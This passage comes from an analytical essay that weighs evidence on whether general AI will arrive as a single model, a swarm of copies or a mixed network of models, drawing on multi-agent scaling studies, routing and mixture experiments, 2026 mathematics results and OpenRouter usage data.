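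The formula also assumes that a single agent keeps improving as it gets more tokens. If a single agent stops improving after a million tokens and a swarm does better, no number of tokens would let the single agent match the swarm. The group then has a capability that its members lack. An apparent example is the task Park and colleagues found, which communicating copies solve reliably and no single agent solves.

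### Why more agents stop helping

*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) uses a simulation to examine where the losses come from. The simulation represents a task as a graph of steps in which no step can start until the steps it depends on are finished. A typical graph has about 723 steps in 17 layers, and a step takes 1 unit of time in the top layer and 10 in the deepest. Chai fitted the shape of the graphs to two real searches by AI agents, one for a better recipe for training a language model and one for an image generator. A single agent works through the graph one step at a time. The "standard swarm" adds a coordinator. Each time one agent has nothing left that it can begin, the coordinator launches another on a step that is available.

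These numbers limit how much time any swarm could save. Chai's formulas for the size of each layer and the work it takes imply roughly 3,000 units of work in a typical graph. The longest chain runs through all 17 layers and takes 93.5 units of work. Adding agents cannot shorten this chain, so even a million agents could complete the graph only about 32 times as fast as one.

Chai scores each run by coverage, the share of steps finished, and by the best result found. In the two real searches, the best recipe lay 94 and 92 per cent of the way down the graph. In the simulation, about five in six variations near the top improve on what they build on, but only about one in three do in the deepest layer. A swarm can try many variations in the same layer at once, but it still has to go through the layers one after another to reach the best ones. A single agent could eventually do every step in a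 model like this, so the simulation is useful for estimating speed but can't show whether a group can do something that no member could.

Naam argues from experimental results that this limit is severe. More agents solve many problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. Naam's charts show that the measured gains are far smaller than those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion from self-improving AI. Ord reached a different conclusion about this danger and was disappointed that λ was not lower, because a lower value would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

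They may disagree partly because they measure different things. A λ of 0.5 means that a hundredfold increase in agents is worth ten times the tokens, but tokens have diminishing returns, so ten times the tokens may improve a model's score on hard problems only slightly. Other measures have their own problems. Naam reports that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold, which would correspond to an exponent of about 0.1. However, experiments need scarce hardware as well as tokens, and this figure counts a well-chosen experiment the same as a pointless one.

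Naam treats the conclusion as provisional. It could change if agents became much better at splitting problems into parallel parts, though Naam suspects this may depend as much on the problems as on the agents. It would also weaken if swarms produced the conceptual breakthroughs that self-improving AI might need, and Naam regards whether they can as the harder question. Naam plans to test predictions against Anthropic's newly released data.

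### Parallel and sequential tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams. The revised version covers 260 configurations, made from nine models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six benchmarks, and five ways of organising the work. These five were a single agent, agents working in isolation, agents under an orchestrator, agents debating as equals, and agents that had an orchestrator but could also communicate directly. All agents in a configuration used the same model. Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and gave every system the same total iteration limit, so each member of a team got fewer iterations than a single agent.

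| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

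Averaged over every benchmark and type of team, the change was −0.3 per cent, but that average combines large gains and large losses. In the finance tasks, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and an orchestrator could combine their findings. A single agent searched these sources in turn and did not study any of them deeply enough. On PlanCraft, where agents make objects in the game Minecraft, all four kinds of team did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. To make a certain kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and checking the inventory to another, though every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did necessary work.

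Agents working in isolation had the lowest average, 37.0 per cent against 46.6 for a single agent. The system joined their outputs together without selecting a successful one, so the result is not good evidence against independent attempts.

Under Ord's formula, a team can beat one agent on an equal budget only if λ is greater than 1. The finance result therefore suggests that λ depends on the task as well as the model. Some of that gain may also come from teams using more tokens than the single agent, even with equal numbers of iterations. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

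They also found that teams help less as the single agent gets better. In their statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score in standardised units. It reaches zero at *P* = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. A single agent that already scores higher than this has less room to improve, and the cost of coordination outweighs what the others add. In the published version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the threshold correctly predicts the effect of teams in 94 per cent of validation configurations on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

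The paper now describes the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal principle, and its data contain exceptions. On Workbench, single agents averaged 62.9 per cent, but debating teams still did slightly better. On the finance tasks, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5 per cent alone, just above the threshold, and 79 per cent under an orchestrator. Whether a task divides into independent parts seems to matter more than how well one agent does it.

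Teams, like scaffolds, may still help with harder tasks after new models score above 45 per cent on all six of these tests. The teams in these experiments also had at most four agents, running on 2025 models with little or no training in working together.

### A swarm trained to divide the work

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes a model trained as an orchestrator that can create subagents and hand them parts of a task. The subagents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator. Moonshot chose this design because it is hard to tell which agent's work led to a team's success.

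An orchestrator in training can easily end up doing all the work itself. Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating subagents, and another for subtasks the subagents finished, so that the orchestrator would gain nothing by starting agents with no useful work. The company reduced both to zero by the end of training, leaving only the reward for the result.

Moonshot limited the orchestrator's time, and not its total work, by counting "critical steps". At each stage of a task, this count includes the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

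critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage takes 21 critical steps, although the agents run 34 steps in total. Dividing the subagents' work evenly, at 11 steps each, would cut the stage to 12 critical steps.

According to Kimi, the swarm can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls, and it finishes up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. On a test of wide web searches, it raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8 to 79.0 per cent. This gain doesn't show that a swarm is better on an equal budget, because the training rule limits time but lets total tokens grow.

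In the *Kimi K2.5* model card, a single agent scores 60.6 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. It scores 74.9 per cent with context management, which trims the agent's history as it grows, and the swarm scores 78.4 per cent. A single agent can therefore get about four fifths of the swarm's 17.8-point advantage through context management. The remaining 3.5 points might come from working as a group or from using more tokens.

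Fresh contexts can also make a swarm cheaper. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that the company's open-source version of Moonshot's swarm beat one long-context agent on both cost and output in a security audit of 512 source files, containing about 2.4 million tokens. Doubleword was testing its own software, but arithmetic makes the lower cost plausible. Suppose an agent opens one file at a time, keeps every file in its context and reprocesses the whole context at each step. It would process about 616 million tokens. If 32 agents working the same way took 16 files each, they would process about 20 million in total.

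Providers reduce the gap by charging less for text that a model has already processed. More importantly, one agent could get the same saving by clearing its context after every 16 files, though it would take longer. A comparison on an equal budget should therefore let the single agent reset its context and keep notes, so that it isn't handicapped by a worse scaffold.

### Four results in mathematics

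Swarms became famous in autumn 2026 for a series of mathematical results. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. It shows that in finite time the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point at which a smooth flow breaks down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model and includes a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the swarm, which worked for 88 hours, had 10,000 agents.

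OpenAI's staff steered the agents but say they contributed little mathematics. The announcement still caused a controversy, which Conover (2026) reported the next day in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*. According to a VentureBeat report linked in the introduction to Naam's essay, OpenAI could not rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex. If it did, some of the credit for the ideas would belong to a person outside the swarm, though this would not affect whether the proof is correct.

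Ord's formula gives a rough estimate of how long one agent would have taken to do what the swarm did in four days. With λ at 0.5, 10,000 agents achieve as much as one agent that uses 100 times as many tokens as each of them. One agent working at the same speed would therefore have taken 8,800 hours, or about a year. With λ at 0.48 it would have taken ten months, and with λ at 0.70 about six years. The single agent would also have used far fewer tokens than the swarm, 1 per cent as many with λ at 0.5.

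This estimate extrapolates λ far beyond swarms of four or ten agents, and it assumes that a single agent could work effectively on the task for a year. Current models' time horizons are much shorter than that. If a single agent would lose track of the task after a month, then the swarm did something that no copy could have done alone. This is hard to test, because OpenAI would have to run the comparison for a year, and it would have a better model long before the end.

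Two other results involved proofs that people had already found. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of its agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) describes how the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

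This kind of work suits a swarm unusually well. Mathematicians had already divided the argument into thousands of lemmas, and Lean can check each one independently. An agent that could prove the hardest lemma could in principle prove them all, one after another. The projects are therefore strong evidence that a swarm can work quickly, but weak evidence that it can do what no single member can. If Axiom's agents ran on several developers' models, the project would belong with the mixed networks.

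In December 2026 Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of algebraic objects called class groups. Radar Digital's report that month says that a team of agents on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. The result was new mathematics, but Pagano's guidance makes it harder to tell how much the number of agents contributed.

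None of the four results appears to have a public single-agent run on the same budget for comparison. Laboratories also have more reason to announce a swarm that solved a famous problem than one that failed on the same budget. A company whose model could solve such problems alone would still run thousands of copies to solve them before its rivals. So these successes would be likely whether general AI was arriving as a single model or as a swarm.

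A smaller experiment could test whether copies of an agent achieve more by communicating than one agent does with the same number of tokens. A laboratory could choose a problem that fifty agents solve in four hours and give a single agent the same total tokens, letting it keep notes and reset its context. The single agent would take about eight days. The laboratory could repeat both runs a dozen times on several problems that do not split neatly into parts. If the single agent kept failing where the fifty kept succeeding, communication between the copies would be adding a capability.

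For now, the controlled experiments slightly favour a single model over a swarm, because most of the swarm's gains disappear on the same budget or come from better handling of context. The results in mathematics slightly favour swarms, because they show that very large ones can stay productive on hard problems. A reasonable estimate of the probability of this whole pattern of results is 0.6 on both the monolithic and swarm paths, and perhaps 0.5 on the mixed path, where teams of different models should have produced more of the famous results. The invented forecaster would move from 53, 36 and 11 per cent for the monolithic, swarm and mixed paths to about 54, 37 and 9.

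## Do different or specialised models add what the best general model lacks?

Copies of one model share its gaps, however many of them work together. A network of different models could fill those gaps if the models failed at different tasks, a property researchers call complementarity.

### What two models could gain from each other

Suppose model A solves 60 per cent of a set of tasks and model B solves 50 per cent. The value of pairing them depends on how many tasks both can solve.

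| Both solve | Only A | Only B | Neither | At least one | Most that B can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 0 points |
| 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 70% | 10 points |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 20 points |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | 100% | 40 points |

In the top row, B solves nothing that A can't. The third row shows the result if A and B fail independently, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

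The last column assumes a perfect router, one that always sends a task to a model that can solve it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, define its accuracy over *N* questions as

A = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₘ *Y*ᵢₘ

where *Y*ᵢₘ is 1 if model *m* answers question *i* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A real router must choose before it sees any answers. In the third row, its choice matters only for the 50 per cent of tasks that exactly one model solves. Always choosing A is right for three fifths of those. A router that is right for 70 per cent of them scores 30 + 0.7 × 50 = 65 per cent overall, a quarter of the possible gain, and a router that is right for half of them scores 55 per cent, which is worse than using A alone.

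Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best router on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, and very different designs scored almost the same. The routers had mostly learned which models are good on average, which is little help when a generally weaker model is the right choice. On one benchmark, the 14 per cent of questions that few models could answer accounted for 65 per cent of the shortfall. Using ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and further training raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

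*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern. For its pool of 20 small models, *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives average scores of 68.0 per cent for the best single model, 71.9 for the best router and 91.6 for a perfect router. The best router therefore captured about a sixth of the possible gain. In a separate pool of leading models, the best routers were up to 4 per cent more accurate than GPT-5, or matched it for up to 31.7 per cent less money. Several other routers did worse than GPT-5 alone.

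Some of the perfect router's lead is luck. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports that a perfect choice among four models would beat the best of them by 27.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But GPQA questions have four options, so four models that guessed at random would score 25 per cent each, and a perfect router choosing among their guesses would score 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent. A fairer measure of how well the models complement each other would compare a perfect choice among the four models with a perfect choice among four answers from the best model. Luck doesn't explain the whole lead, though. When Lu and colleagues replaced single answers with the majority of ten on one benchmark, the perfect router's score fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 per cent.

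The best test with recent models is small. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, the same 294 questions twice. The questions covered seven types of task in Korean, English and Hindi. The best single model was right both times on 245 questions and cost $7.69 per run. A fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of task type and language got 262 right for $3.33. Other models could answer 29 of the questions that the best model missed, and choosing the most accurate model for each task type, regardless of language, recovered 21 of them.

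These results overstate the mixture's advantage, because Lee chose the table using the same 294 questions used to score it. Each combination of task type and language had 14 models to choose from and only 14 questions, so luck probably raised the winner's score a little. Rerunning the test changed 5.4 per cent of individual results. Still, a gain of up to six points at less than half the cost is a good reason for a business to use several models. It is much weaker evidence that the group can do kinds of work that its best member can't.

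### Blending answers

*Harnessing the Wisdom of LLM Crowds through Complementarity-Driven Iterative Collaboration* (2026) points out that a router can't solve a task that none of its models can solve. To solve such a task, a group of models has to combine partial answers. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024), several models each answer a question, and another model, the aggregator, writes a final answer from their drafts. Using only open models, this system beat GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions.

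Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, tested whether the gain came from using different models. They kept the aggregator but replaced the six models' drafts with six drafts from the strongest of them. That model alone had a win rate of 53.1 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent for the mixture and 65.7 per cent for the repeated drafts.

They then used three small specialists, one for general knowledge, one for code and one for mathematics, and tried 13 mixtures. Averaged over tests of all three subjects, the results were:

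| Who writes the six drafts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Coding model, one answer and no aggregator | 54.7% |
| Coding model, six drafts | 59.7% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 60.0% |
| The right specialist for each subject, six drafts | 62.7% |

Li, Lin and colleagues count the last row as a win for repeated drafts from one model. But that row uses a different model for each of three subjects, so it is also a win for a network that sends each subject to the right specialist. Blending specialists' answers added almost nothing over repetition, while choosing the right specialist added three points.

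They explain the weakness of blending with a trade-off. Across about 70 mixtures for each subject, they fitted the equation

*t* = α*q* + β*d* + γ

where *t* is the final score, *q* the average accuracy of the drafts and *d* their diversity, with *q* and *d* in standardised units. Both helped, but quality mattered more in every subject. For mathematics, α was 4.7 and β was 2.8. Adding a weaker model for variety therefore often costs more in quality than it gains in diversity.

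These were 2024 models, and the results of the few newer tests conflict. *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) ran its voting procedure with a mixed group and then with only the group's best model, and the mixed group did better. But *RAL2M* (2026) describes how weaker models trained on overlapping data can make the same mistake and outvote a stronger one.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), averaging GPT-5's forecasts with Gemini 3 Pro's gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, because the models' forecasts were so similar. Adding an open model fine-tuned for forecasting gained about 2.7 points, and the best blend gave that model more than half the weight. Combining a general model with a cheaper, differently trained one may therefore help more than combining it with another lab's general model.

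### Orchestrators that learn whom to call

*Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) describes the Conductor, a model with 7 billion parameters that Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, trained to divide work among larger models. The Conductor reads a problem and writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step it writes an instruction, picks a worker model and decides which earlier answers that worker may read. The workers were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models. Training required only 960 problems. The Conductor received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, 0.5 for a wrong one and 0 if the software couldn't read its plan.

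The Conductor learned some sensible ways to divide work among models. On programming problems, it did best when Gemini and Claude planned and GPT-5 wrote the final code.

NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trains an 8-billion-parameter model called Orchestrator to use web search, a code interpreter, models specialised in code or mathematics, and general models including GPT-5. Only correct answers earn a reward, and its size also depends on the money and time spent and on which tools the user prefers.

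| Test | Best single model | Mixed system |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPT-5, 82.9% | Conductor, 83.9% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | GPT-5, 90.8% | Conductor, 93.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 84.8% | Conductor, 87.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | GPT-5 with tools, 35.1% | Orchestrator, 37.1% |
| FRAMES (factual research) | GPT-5 with tools, 74.0% | Orchestrator, 76.3% |
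| τ²-Bench (using software tools) | GPT-5 with tools, 77.7% | Orchestrator, 80.2% |

The mixed systems won every row by one to three points. The last win is doubtful because OpenAI had reported a τ²-Bench score of 84.2 per cent for GPT-5, which Su and colleagues could not reproduce. Nielsen and colleagues point out that GPT-5 had improved on its predecessor, o3, by similar amounts: 3.3 points on AIME and 2.7 on GPQA. OpenAI released those two models about four months apart, so the Conductor's lead was equivalent to a few months of progress.

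The Conductor's lead was much larger when Nielsen and colleagues held every worker to its minimum reasoning budget. On AIME, it scored 66.7 per cent to GPT-5's 46.7, a lead of 20 points that shrank to 2.5 with the full budget. A ceiling effect explains only some of the drop, because the lead also fell in log-odds, from 0.83 to 0.34. Having one worker reason and another write the answer probably restored some of the reasoning that the minimum budget had removed.

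The savings are easier to establish. Across Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES, Orchestrator cost an average of 9.2 cents a question and took less than half as long as GPT-5 with tools, which cost 30.2 cents. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the Conductor scored 93.1 per cent for 0.9 cents a question, while a majority vote over five GPT-5 answers scored 91.3 per cent for 1.4 cents.

When Su and colleagues gave Orchestrator a new set of models without GPT-5, its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 37.1 to 22.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models in the new set, scored 19.8 per cent with basic tools. Orchestrator scored about two points higher than a leading model in each set, and most of its score on this exam depended on having a strong general model to call. Its lead was larger on FRAMES, where it scored 73.8 per cent with the new models and Opus 4.1 scored 63.5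 per cent alone.

Neither experiment fully separates a mixed network from a same-model swarm. That test would need a second Conductor, trained in the same way but allowed to call only copies of the best worker. If it did as well as the original, the gain would come from planning and checking. In the nearest comparison in Nielsen and colleagues, GPT-5 revised its own answer up to five times, but without a trained planner. This raised its average only from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent at the minimum budget, compared with 72.4 for the Conductor.

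Sakana has since turned the idea into a product. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of orchestrators that look like a single model to the user, with a faster version and a slower one that calls on more workers. The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) notes that Fugu still depends on the models in its pool, and that Sakana used proprietary models such as Claude Opus for its benchmarks. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) says orchestration consistently beats isolated models, but describes June's version as showing that orchestration can match the leading closed models. Matching the best general model is an achievement for a small company, but on the mixed path a network should eventually outperform it.

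### Specialists in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad shows how quickly a specialised system can lose its lead. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof, which wrote proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, together with AlphaGeometry 2, which handled geometry. They solved four of the six problems and scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal standard (Google DeepMind, 2025). The systems needed two to three days of computation, while contestants have four and a half hours per session (Popular Science, *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*).

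A year later, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for gold, and OpenAI reported the same result. Both companies used general-purpose reasoning models that worked in ordinary language, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said OpenAI's model was not specific to the olympiad.

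Google's Gemini was a general model, but it had some of a specialist's preparation. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the company's statement that it had trained Gemini on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions, and added hints on how to approach olympiad problems. This still fits the monolithic path, in which one model absorbs skills that used to need separate systems.

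The pattern continued in 2026, when general models, including Claude and an internal version of Gemini 4, ran the teams of agents behind that autumn's results in mathematics. The formal proof checker is the part of AlphaProof's approach still in use, now as a tool for general models. It verifies proofs but doesn't find them, so its continued use is weak evidence for a network of specialised models.

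### Where specialists last

Protein structure prediction is the usual example of a task where a specialised model adds something the best general model lacks. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment, and from the sequences of related proteins. A model trained mainly on text has much less of this data to learn from. A small network built for the task also costs less to run than a large general one.

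The continued use of AlphaFold is nevertheless weak evidence for the collective path. General AI only has to match what people routinely do, and people can't work out a protein's structure by looking at its sequence. Using AlphaFold therefore doesn't reveal a gap in a general model's intelligence, just as it doesn't in a biologist's. Specialised models that do ordinary human work, such as controlling a robot's hands in an unfamiliar kitchen, would be more informative. Nielsen and colleagues suggest adding both kinds of specialist to the Conductor's workers, with AlphaFold and a robot-control model as examples.

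*LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compared a language model that had seen a few examples with XGBoost, a standard method for predicting outcomes from tables of data, which builds many small decision trees. On the records of 300 patients, both were right for 65.3 per cent, XGBoost alone for 17.0 per cent and the language model alone for 3.0 per cent. A router that always picked the better model for each patient would therefore have added only three points to XGBoost's 82.3 per cent. A simple router based on XGBoost's confidence did not improve on XGBoost.

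The specialist clearly won, but XGBoost is free software that an agent able to write code can train on a new table in minutes. If a general model selects XGBoost when a problem needs it, trains it and interprets the output, it has done what a human statistician would do, so it makes sense to count the system as a single model with a tool. The same applies to specialists the model did not build, provided it could do the full range of routine human work without them.

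The system counts as a mixed network if the best general model fails at many ordinary jobs without the specialists, even when given more time and money. An evaluator could test this by removing one specialist at a time and recording which jobs fail.

### Do skills rise together?

AI models that rank high on benchmarks in one field tend to rank high in other fields too, so their skills are not entirely separate. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on many pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. A correlation of 0.68 means that one ranking accounts for a bit under half of the variation in the other (0.68² = 0.46), so models may still have particular strengths.

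Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for the patterns behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that explains the most variation between models, then the combination that explains the most of what remains. Epoch AI found one large component, which it calls general capability, and a second that was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second, such as Claude, tend to be good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics.

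A mixed network of general models would have to exploit that leftover variation, which seems small. This is compatible with Lee's finding that choosing a model by task type helps, because models can rank similarly on most tests and still differ by a few points on each. It also doesn't show how often two models with the same score fail on different questions.

The common factor behind benchmark scores may look stronger than it is. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which inflates the correlations. Similarly, shoe size predicts vocabulary among children aged four to fourteen because both increase with age. To test for a common factor among current models, an analyst should compare models released within the same few months.

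A common factor could also arise because laboratories train their models on much the same internet text and copy one another's methods. The models would then improve at the same skills even if those skills were unrelated.

The results also depend on which tests and models are included. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study of language models in 2023 found three factors while another found only one. Specialised models are mostly missing from the data because many can't take the same tests as general models (AlphaFold, for example, can't answer law exam questions), so the analyses will tend to find that models are general. Epoch AI acknowledges that its combined index may rate highly specialised models low despite their strength in their own fields.

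A strong common factor also doesn't show that any model is close to general AI. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that in psychology "general intelligence" describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A test that every model fails can't lower those correlations, because it doesn't distinguish the models. Some tasks are trivial for people but hard for models, so *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds human baselines and four separate skill axes. Combining today's general models wouldn't fill a gap they all share, but a specialist trained for the missing skill might.

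### How much this favours a single model

On the monolithic path, general models should overtake specialised models at ordinary work, and combining different models should save money but raise scores by only a few points. The results should be much the same on the swarm path, with repeated attempts by the best model doing about as well as a mixture of models. On the mixed path, the gains from combining models should grow as the number of specialised models increases, and it should become harder to predict a model's strength in one field from its strength in another.

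The evidence so far fits the monolithic and swarm paths better than the mixed path. A reasonable estimate is that we would see this evidence with probability 0.7 if either the monolithic or the swarm path is right, and 0.45 if the mixed path is right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. The invented forecaster would then move from 54 to about 56 per cent on the monolithic path, from 37 to about 38 on the swarm path, and from 9 to about 6 on the mixed path.

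A larger update would be hard to justify because many of these experiments used single questions that one model can attempt alone, and few included a specialist with skills the general models lacked. The results also overlap with the benchmark records, where mixed systems had already failed to stand out.

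## Are specialised models spreading in real deployments?

Firms' purchases provide evidence separate from the experiments on combining models. If specialised models do some ordinary work better than the best general model, firms that need that work should be buying them.

Specialised models differ from small general ones, though people easily confuse the two. Developers train or tune a specialised model for one domain, and the model is weaker in others. Firms buy small general models because they are cheap, although these models are weaker than large ones at almost everything.

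### Tasks, tokens, spending or firms

Suppose a firm uses a small general model to process 1,000 invoices and a large one to review 10 contracts. Each invoice takes 10,000 tokens and each contract takes 100,000. The small model costs $0.20 per million tokens and the large one costs $5.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Small model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Tokens | 10 million | 1 million | 91% |
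| Spending | $2 | $5 | 29% |

A survey of firms would record only that this one uses both models.

Figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from different makers, diverge in the same way. In the week to 6 December 2026, two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek processed 42.2 per cent of the service's tokens, according to 刘 (2026), *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一*. DeepSeek received only 30.6 per cent of requests, followed by OpenAI with 21.4 per cent and Google with 17.6 per cent.

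DeepSeek's position is even weaker when measured by spending. Two weeks earlier, its most popular model processed 65 trillion of the service's 210 trillion tokens. But it received only 5.2 per cent of the money spent on writing code, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 per cent, as 刘 (2026) reported in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*.

Spending is the most useful of these measures for judging between the paths because it gives more weight to work that buyers value, but it doesn't show why they chose a model.

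### The concentration index

Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares:

H = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

If four models have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, H is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. A monopoly scores 1, and *n* equal competitors score 1/*n*, so 0.30 is about as concentrated as a market with 3.3 equal competitors.

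A fall in the index, H, does not by itself show that firms are dividing their work among specialists. If four general models competing for the same customers had 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all usage, H would be 0.30. It would also be 0.30 if coding, translation, law and customer service made up those shares of usage and a different specialist did all the work in each.

Calculating the index separately for each kind of work distinguishes specialised models from general ones. The four specialists would each have a monopoly in their own domain, so H would be 1 in every domain. With four general models that each had the same share across domains, H would be 0.30 in every domain.

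Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using OpenRouter's data for 2025. Translation had an index of nearly 0.8, about the same as a market split 89 to 11 per cent between two models. Many other categories, including programming, health and marketing, scored between 0.3 and 0.5. The index for the whole market was well below those for the individual categories, so buyers were partly choosing different models for different domains.

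However, the leading models in those categories were mostly general ones, and Google's models led in just over half of the twelve. Users with translation work may have settled on the same cheap general model, because translation doesn't need a very capable one. They paid an average of 17 cents per million input tokens, while users working on search engine optimisation paid $1.40. So even an index for each domain can't show whether users chose a model for its specialised skill or for its low price.

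In a 2026 article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis repeated the main finding that no single model dominates across all uses and that different uses need very different levels of capability.

### Usage on OpenRouter and Azure

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with downloadable weights reached about a third of usage on OpenRouter by late 2025. The study, by OpenRouter staff and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, covered more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. It used records of each request but not the text.

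They also found that people used different makers' models for different things. Programming and technology made up more than 80 per cent of the use of Anthropic's Claude, while roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. These patterns resemble specialisation, but they describe how people used the models, not what the models could do. Roleplay users may prefer open models such as DeepSeek's because those models often have looser content filters. A year later, a DeepSeek model ranked sixth in spending on coding.

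In this study, small open models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), lost share to medium and large ones. Usage varied little with price. A model that cost 10 per cent less had only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more usage.

The best example of a successful specialist is Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that xAI released in August 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that it quickly took market share from Google and Anthropic and replaced Anthropic's models as the leader in programming. But xAI had promoted it as fast and cheap, and gave it away for a time. Its success shows that programmers will use a cheaper specialist, but not that it wrote better code than the best general model. By early September 2026, it was no longer among the ten most used models in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*. None of those ten was named as a coding model, and two were free versions.

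Use of cheap general models has grown much faster. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026) reports that weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 7.18 trillion tokens to 210 trillion in a year. Four of the most used models at the end of that period were inexpensive "Flash" versions from DeepSeek, Z.AI and Tencent. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November 2026, while spending rose only 7.6-fold. The average price per token therefore fell by 83 per cent.

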